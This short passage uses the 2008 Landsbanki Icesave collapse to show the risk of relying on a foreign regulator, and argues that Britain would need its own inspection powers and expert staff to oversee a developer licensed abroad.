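Recognising a foreign licence also means depending on the foreign regulator's competence. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in October 2008, about 300,000 British savers had money in its Icesave accounts. European rules had left Iceland's regulator mainly responsible for checking that the bank was sound, and the British government had to repay the savers. Britain would need the right to carry out its own inspections of a developer, and enough experts to notice when the home regulator had missed something.
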